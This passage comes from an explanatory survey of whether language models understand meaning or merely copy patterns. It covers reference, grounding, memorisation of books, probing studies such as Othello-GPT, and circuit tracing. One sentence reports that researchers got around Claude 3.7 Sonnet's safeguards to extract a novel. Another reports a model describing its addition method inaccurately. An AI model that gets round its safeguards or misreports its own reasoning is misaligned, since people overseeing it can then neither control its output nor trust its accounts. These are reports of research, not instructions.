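If the learner stops after 1,000, it has received the same answers from two different languages, so it represents the expressions the same way in both. It will then be wrong about one of the languages at 1,001. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because after any finite number of questions M might be one more than the largest n the learner tried. Merrill and colleagues give an English counterpart, in which a text states that there is a number and that n is less than it, but never gives the number.

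They thought this strengthened Bender and Koller's case, and they expected natural language to be harder still, because the truth of an English sentence also depends on the state of the world. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports experiments in which actual models became substantially worse at emulating meaning when a language was not transparent.

The impossibility proof is sound but narrow. It requires the learner to be correct in every one of infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. The result is also not specific to machines, because a person with the same evidence could not find M either. Finally, the proof counts only assertions of equality as evidence, while a real text might simply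 state the number.

The positive result has a different limit, which is that the learner that files "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" under position 4 can tell which expressions are equal without knowing what any of them stands for. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is identifying things in the world, a system with only text cannot have it in any direct sense. Their transparent languages show that, at least in simple cases, such a system need not eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding.

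*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which roughly half of specialists in language processing accepted that text could be enough for a model to gain a nontrivial understanding of language. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that settling the question requires studying the models' internal representations, as researchers have since begun to do.

### Can words refer if the speaker knows nothing?

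Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Linzen, a linguist, both at New York University, begin by comparing two cases. In one, ants leave tracks in the sand that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a logic student named Luke sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

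Suppose Luke got the sentence from a one-line article and has read nothing else about Peano. His only real belief about Peano is false and describes Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two apart. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. This view, called externalism, was developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. It holds that reference depends on a word's history and not on what is in the speaker's head. In Putnam's example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must still mean beeches when that person says it.

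A language model's training text has this kind of history too. The word "Peano" in that text comes from people who were talking about Peano, whether or not the model can detect this. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers, which they don't claim to have settled. Membership may require an intention, at least an implicit one, to use words as the community does, which Luke has and ants lack. Models are a hard case, though Mandelkern and Linzen warn against requiring more of them than of small children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

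The requirement of an intention can't simply be dropped. A real parrot that has learned "Peano" from a logician is also linked to Peano by a causal chain, but few people would say that it was talking about him. So the reply depends on whether a model's inner workings amount to an intention, which is the question Bender's side would want to debate. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models have intentions of a sort, because their internal states shape what they write and probably include some implicit planning, but they present this as likely and do not show it.

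Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer to things in the world. They distinguish this from Bender and Koller's question, which was whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's sentences can be true or false about the world before any reader interprets them, which contradicts the idea that readers supply all the meaning. But this is a modest achievement, because a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing true about it, as Luke does with Peano. Bender and Koller's octopus could likewise refer to coconuts and still be unable to help someone fend off a bear.

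### What kind of grounding matters?

People who say language models lack "grounding" mean different things by it. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored impressions of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The other speaker's use of "dog", so that both mean the same thing |
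| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is fundamental. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only links it to another representation, and someone still has to explain what makes that an image of a dog. The same problem arises if the word is linked to other words, other speakers' concepts or a database.

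Philosophers have developed theories, originally for brains, of how an internal state can be about something. On these theories, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke doesn't represent fire, and can't misrepresent it. To represent something, a state must also have a history of learning or selection that gave it the job of carrying that information. Certain neurons in the visual system have the job of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it, so when one fires with no edge present, its firing is an error.

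Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the requirement about information, because people wrote the training text in response to the world. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, which they know about only from what others have said and written. The requirement about history is harder to meet, because success at predicting the next token depends only on text. They answer that post-training can supply the right history, since people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness. If a state survives this training because it helps produce true answers, then its function is to track facts, and a false answer is a real misrepresentation. They acknowledge that, by this standard, a model's states could be about the world without the model having a mind or understanding anything.

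The raters reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, training favours the mistake, and it becomes unclear whether a state's function is to track the facts or the raters' opinions. Training on answers that a program can check avoids this problem. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post about the paper, objected that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents something, but representation would then be a much weaker property than the one people usually have in mind when they ask whether a chatbot means what it says.

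*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that people ground their words through perception and action, and that any grounding a model has comes from humans. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Models do depend on humans for grounding, but it is less clear that this prevents them from learning what words mean, because a person who has learned about uranium from books also depends on others for that knowledge.

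The argument from post-training conflicts less with Bender and Koller than it seems to. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and said their argument does not apply to training data that specify relations of meaning, such as reading comprehension tests. People's ratings of whether an answer is true plausibly go beyond form in the same way, so a chatbot trained on such ratings could learn some meaning without refuting the 2020 paper. The real conflict is over base models, for which Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively, in a post on the final 2026 version of their paper, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in formal domains. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the state of the board because doing so improves its predictions.

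### Models trained on images as well as text

Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It would have no way to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers of real image-and-text models supply the connection by training them on pictures with captions, for example by having the model predict whether a caption belongs to a picture. This places "dog" close to pictures of dogs in the model's internal space. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text with added data of this kind, to the extent that the data represented what speakers intended.

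This allowance considerably narrows the claim that language models have no access to meaning, since many current models accept images. The 2020 definition alone does not imply that claim for such models, so the dispute becomes about how much access they have.

Captions probably give a system only a little of the meaning. A caption shows which words go with which picture, but gives little indication of why anyone would mention what the picture shows. The definition of meaning pairs expressions with intents, and a photograph is at best evidence of an intent. The Dutch children who watched German television heard speech alongside pictures and still did not learn German. But Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on images and text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone, so pictures seem to add something.

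Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A model trained to predict the recordings of millions of people would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. It would have far more information about the world than a language model, but it would still only have recordings, just as a language model only has text. We would still need to explain what makes its internal states about footballs. Attaching a language model to a robot does not help if the model only translates instructions into commands for a separate controller.

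They see a more interesting case in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's body and records of its movements. At least some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that have the intended effect on the world. Such a model would be better able to help someone fend off a bear with sticks, and its training data includes more than form.

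## How much of what models write is copied from their training data?

The claim that models mostly copy passages from their training data is stronger than Bender's own view that they remix it. Researchers can test the claim by searching the training data for a model's output, or by giving the model the start of a training passage and seeing whether it produces the rest. The results seem to conflict. Searches turn up few long matches for ordinary output, but continuation tests show that some models have memorized nearly all of certain novels.

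### Searching for matches

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Suppose a corpus has only two sentences, "The old dog slept under the table" and "She hid under the broken piano", and a model writes "The old dog slept under the broken piano". All seven of its two-word runs are in the corpus. Only one of its five four-word runs, "slept under the broken", is new.

| Length of run (n) | Runs in the sentence | New runs | Share of runs that are new | Share of words outside any match of n words or more |
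|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

Half of the sentence's five-word runs are new, but only 25% of its words ("broken" and "piano") fall outside the six-word match with the first sentence. The sentence as a whole is new, although every word in it appears in at least one of the two originals.

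Training corpora are too large to scan for each query, so search programs use an index called a suffix array, which sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a run of words is then much like finding a word in a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that starts a search at each word of a model's answer and keeps only the longest matches. In a short biography of Celine Dion, it found "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "performing at a young age and gained". The first contains a fact that most biographies of her would include, and the second is a stock phrase, so neither shows that the model copied a particular page.

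Human writing provides the necessary baseline. McCoy and colleagues made this comparison early, in their RAVEN study, which first appeared in 2021 and measured how novel a model's text was rather than how much training text an attacker could extract. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues compared models with human writers by the share of n-grams of each length that already appear in a reference corpus. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, counted words instead, as in the last column of the table, and added up the results over many lengths into a Creativity Index. They gave models such as GPT-3, ChatGPT and Llama 2 the opening sentence of a novel, poem or speech, had them write several paragraphs, and checked these against 900 million web documents. Human writing scored higher than the models' writing, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches.

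The human texts were published books, popular poems and famous speeches, so this shows that the models were less original than accomplished writers, a high standard. Post-training on human preferences made the models even less original, lowering the index by 30% on average. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, that fall shrank to 9%, which suggests that the training mainly pushed models towards certain stock wordings. But counting paraphrases also doubled the gap between people and models for novels, to about 103%, because some of the models' new strings were old passages in different words.

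Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) compared chatbots with Reddit users in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chatbots from four companies nearly 3,700 everyday requests, such as for a travel post or a simple explanation, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words. Between 7% and 15% of the output was matching text, depending on the model. For Reddit users who wrote stories or explanations in answer to the same prompts, the median share was zero.

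Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. Many of the shorter matches were phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which two people could easily write independently. But common phrases don't explain all of the overlap, because when Aerni and colleagues asked for news articles, it was almost twice as high for events that the models' training data covered as for later events.

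People copied too. In film reviews, the human average was above 7%, although the median was still zero. Of 135 reviews that overlapped with web text by at least 80%, the researchers found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site.

Both comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the companies had not disclosed their training data, so the comparisons used web text as a stand-in, and the true overlap may be higher. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the copying claim as a description of ordinary output. They support the weaker claim that these models relied on existing phrasing more than human writers do.

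### Asking for the rest of a passage

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of base models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. They counted a passage as memorised only if the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, matched the original exactly.

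Larger models memorised more. A tenfold increase in size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages reproduced. Models were also much more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the corpus. Longer prompts also increased the share reproduced. The largest model, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. These figures are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

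To test whether larger models are just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had learned from a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

That study could not fully separate the effect of repetition from other features of the text, since a sentence that appears often may also be easy to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by planting passages in the training data. They randomly chose how often each book extract, biography or test question would appear, from never to 256 times, and trained models with one billion or eight billion parameters. Repetition increased memorisation, and the larger models memorised passages after fewer repeats. However, the same number of copies had less effect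 in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, because the larger corpus diluted each passage. When passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them.

Web corpora contain a lot of repetition. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open training corpus, were duplicates. In the Pile, more than 60% were duplicates, partly because its makers deliberately included some sources several times.

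A model can continue a text exactly without having memorised it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as a calendar beginning on Friday, December 19, which a model continued correctly through the following week. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens by testing the model OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. With continuations of ten tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones. So roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was due to the ordinary predictability of English and Wikipedia.

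With continuations of 50 tokens, the model's output matched the original for 0.74% of the Wikipedia passages it had trained on and almost none of the others. Matches this long are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but they were rare even for training passages.

### Whole books

An average can hide a few texts that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, used the first 50 tokens of each as a prompt, and calculated how likely the model was to write exactly the next 50. If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole continuation is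 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%. They counted a continuation as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they also tested books published after the models were trained, and nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations came close to the threshold.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion parameters) had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages and less than 2% of most of the 200 books, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words, it regenerated almost the entire novel. The table uses two stricter thresholds and compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. All three models were trained on Books3.

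| Model | *Harry Potter*, continuations with a probability of 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

These figures are lower bounds, because a longer prompt can reveal more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the measured share that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

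A model can also store text that it would almost never write. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues compared each book with a later one by the same author, and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. On this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But 100,000 attempts at each passage would be expected to produce only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least likely memorised passages had probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, so producing one of them at a thousand attempts per second would probably take several times the age of the universe.

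Chatbots can also memorize whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting around its safeguards, and about three-quarters from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They got only 4% from GPT-4.1, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text.

### How much can a model store?

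Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 64 × 11 = 704 bits

of information. If P is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence, the amount it has memorised is

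704 + log₂ P bits

A model that has learned the sequence perfectly gives it a probability of 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so the model has memorised all 704 bits. A model that has learned nothing gives the sequence a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and has memorised none of them.

As the researchers added more sequences, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached its limit at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, measured with made-up facts.

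Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real web text, after removing duplicates. The models memorised small training sets, but once a set exceeded their capacity, they began to get better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. With the largest training sets, the models were hardly any more likely to reproduce training passages than unseen ones.

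This finding is compatible with a model reciting *Harry Potter*, because a model can store many books in full and still have no room for most of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 250 billion bits. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits at eight bits each, so the model could hold more than 100,000 novels of that length if it stored nothing else. Its training text, about 15 trillion tokens, was equivalent to about 200 million such novels, assuming four characters per token. This is only a rough illustration, since it extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller and ignores that text can be compressed. The lower estimates of capacity would leave even less room.

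Repetition helps explain which texts a model memorises. Morris and colleagues had removed duplicates from their data, but web pages quote and repost parts of popular books. In the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues, the seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both parts contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet.

The searches and the continuation tests also measure different things. Aerni and colleagues measured how much of a model's ordinary output already existed, while Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a chosen book a model could reproduce when prompted with the book's own words. A model that can reproduce a book when prompted this way can still write original text in ordinary use.

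### New strings and understanding

A program can produce new strings without understanding anything, so novelty is not evidence against the broader parrot critique. A program that picks words at random from a dictionary would score almost perfectly on any test of n-gram novelty. The word-counting model of the Bible described earlier, which nobody thinks understands the text, could also write sentences that appear nowhere in the Bible.

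Copying does not show a lack of understanding. A judge who quotes a statute word for word may understand it well. Some exact matches also don't involve copying. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen the value of 2¹⁰⁰ in its training data and later writes the same 31 digits. It may have memorised them or worked them out, and we can't tell which from the digits alone.

It is more informative to test what a model can do with text it has stored. Wei and colleagues planted questions in training data from Winogrande, a reasoning test in which models fill a blank with the right person or thing. Models that had seen a question in one format did worse on it in another format than on questions they had never seen. But when the researchers planted biographies in several wordings, the models could answer questions about those people in forms that had not appeared in training.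 The models had stored something in both cases, but they could use it outside the wording they had learned only with the biographies.

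## Do language models represent anything beyond word patterns?

The surface-statistics claim is that word patterns alone explain a model's behaviour. To test it, researchers have looked inside networks for representations of the situation a text describes, and have set tasks where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer. The clearest results come from small networks built for these tests and trained on games or routes. Results from ordinary chatbots bear more directly on the claim but are harder to interpret.

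### Probing and intervention

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model recalculates in turn until the last layer produces the prediction. To probe a model, researchers collect the activations from one layer for many texts that describe situations they already know. They then train a separate, much smaller program, called a probe, to identify the situation from the activations alone. In the earlier example of a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box, the probe would use the activations at the end of the story to predict where the key is. If it predicts correctly for stories it did not train on, the activations contain information about the key's location.

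A successful probe could still mislead in two ways. First, the probe might be computing the information itself from traces of the original words that survive in the activations. Researchers check for this by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry traces of its input. Second, the network might contain the information but never use it.

Intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter the activations until the probe reads "drawer" instead of "box", then let the network continue and check whether its answer changes to match. The words of the story stay the same, so patterns among them can't explain the new answer. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a successful probe, although it only shows what the network does on that task.

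### A board learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times after being placed, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves with a legal move. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square except the four occupied at the start. Nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

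The network trained on random games made an illegal top choice 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The version trained on the remaining games made illegal choices 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

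They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, while a two-layer probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer of the model.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
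|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The same two-layer probe did no better than 25% on the untrained network, which rules out the possibility that the probe was computing the board state by itself.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked one square and changed its disc in the network's activations, for example from white to black. They repeatedly applied the step

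x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. One edit was not enough. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, and could restore the old colour, so the researchers had to repeat the edit at each remaining layer.

The altered board has different legal moves, and the researchers tested whether the network would now predict them. For each position, they counted the legal moves the network missed and the illegal ones it included. Over 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results for the unreachable positions are the most telling, because the network could not have taken the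 right moves from a stored sequence.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the network trained on random games and found that a linear probe could read the board after all. The probe had to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. A probe may therefore fail only because the researchers' labels don't match the way the network encodes the state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout and developed similar internal features.

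Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the general claim that training on sequences can produce only surface statistics. But Othello has exact rules and a complete state that fits on 64 squares, and the model was trained on 20 million games. English text has no such rules, and many subjects appear far less often in a language model's training data than the Othello board did in Othello-GPT's.

### Good directions from a bad map

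In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued that legal moves and successful probes can make a network look better than it is. They imagined a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns hardly ever fill up before the end of the game.

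Their alternative comes from a result in the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two states of a system really differ, then some continuation is possible from one and impossible from the other, though it may be many steps long. A network with a correct model should therefore pass two tests:

- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
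- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the network should allow the continuations that tell them apart.

They applied the tests to networks trained on directions for getting around Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The first network was trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the second on shortest routes after distances were altered slightly to imitate traffic, and the third on random wandering. All three looked excellent at first, since 96% to 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were possible to drive. The first network also found the shortest route 97% of the time.

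Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the turn the network predicted with another legal one and let the network continue.

| Result | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression score | 10% | 5% | 50% |
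| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

A probe could read the current location from the first two networks more than nine times in ten, yet these networks usually failed to treat two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. This illustrates why probing alone is weak evidence.

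It is harder to judge whether the third network had a world model, because it navigated well but the map implied by its routes was incoherent. Vafa and colleagues drew that map, interpreting the routes as favorably as they could, and it still had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels and flyovers crossing above other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Yet the network still completed 97% of its routes when they replaced half of its turns at random.

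Much of the difference in results came from the kind of training data. A network trained only on efficient routes has no examples of recovery from a wrong turn. On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games did well on both compression and distinction, and it played near-perfect games whatever detours the researchers forced on it. The version trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed immediately under the detours. The best-known evidence for a world model therefore holds up only for the version trained on random games.

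Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seatings, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time. This part of the study bears most directly on chatbots, and it shows that a model can answer a task perfectly without consistently tracking the possibilities behind it.

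### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to problems besides orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

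They simulated planets moving around many different suns, recorded the positions at regular intervals, and trained a network to predict the next ones. It predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then gave it a small amount of further training on a new task, which was to output the force on a planet at each point. Newton's law says that this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

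where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had already organised its predictions around forces should need only a few examples. This one produced poor force predictions, and when the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted them, the formula made no physical sense. It also changed from one set of solar systems to another.

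The reasoning behind the test is that a learner's existing model shows in how it generalises from very little data. Vafa and colleagues call this its inductive bias. In the simplest case, they give every state of a system a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled examples, and see how it labels the rest. Over many rounds they measure two probabilities:

R = P(same label | same state)

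D = P(different label | different state)

A network that gives everything the same label gets a perfect R but a D of zero, so both scores are needed. In Othello, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the board itself, so they treated two different boards that allowed the same moves as alike.

That finding is compatible with the intervention on Othello-GPT. A network can compute the board to find the legal moves and still carry over the legal moves most readily to a new task, because its training rewarded them. The finding does mean, though, that a network with a world model won't necessarily use it on other tasks.

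The orbit result is weaker evidence for the surface-statistics claim than it may appear. Kepler's ellipses are a compact model of how planets move, and a network that had learned them could predict positions without forces. The force is also partly hidden in such data, because the path of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, while the force on it does. Neither point explains why the network's law changed between solar systems, which is the best evidence that it had learned separate rules of thumb. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data and a network the size of GPT-2, and looks for the cause in the biases built into a network's design.

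### Tracing a working chatbot

Apart from the seating puzzles and some of the models in Yuan and Søgaard's study, all the evidence so far comes from networks that were never trained on English sentences. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic.

Single activations in a model of that size rarely correspond to anything recognisable, so the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model. This network uses far more units, called features, with only a few active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, a method known as circuit tracing. They then tested the graph by suppressing or adding features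 in the original model, the same general kind of intervention as the one on Othello-GPT.

In one case the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Word association could produce this answer, since Dallas, Austin and "capital" often appear in the same texts. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said Dallas, so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, much as the surface-statistics claim would predict, and both paths contributed to the answer.

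In another case, a model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written the first word of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they put in "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". Predicting one token at a time evidently doesn't prevent a later word from shaping the earlier ones.

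These are chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network is an approximation that misses part of what the model does. One of their findings also supports the sceptics' view. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model's answer described the textbook method of carrying the one. This was plausible text about addition, but it did not describe the computation the model had just performed.

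### Languages that nobody speaks

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) examined the claim by looking only at what models write. They defined the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the view that a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained by which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax and similar regularities among symbols. They tested what people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply, not what Bender and her co-authors had meant by it.

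They described an invented language in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules that made the correct output look very unlike ordinary text. A model that relied on familiar patterns would tend towards the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base model Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 32B, which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task 50 times, usually with three different wordings of the instructions. The seven tasks fell into three groups.

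The first group tested whether strange letters in the prompt could by themselves cause strange output. One prompt asked for a 20-sentence story. A second listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as VF and PX, said that one could build a language out of them, and then asked for a story in English. A third gave the same list and asked for a story in the new language. The table shows the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

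| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, story in English | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The researchers removed material such as reasoning notes before calculating the figures for Qwen and OLMo. Seeing the letters had a small effect on every model, but in three of the four, the instruction to use them had a far larger effect. For the base model, the researchers could not reliably tell the second and third conditions apart.

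This group is the least convincing of the three. The prompts ended differently, and one included a request for a story "in English". English text follows a request containing those words in practically any corpus, so a fairly shallow pattern could produce much of the difference. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts were not otherwise identical.

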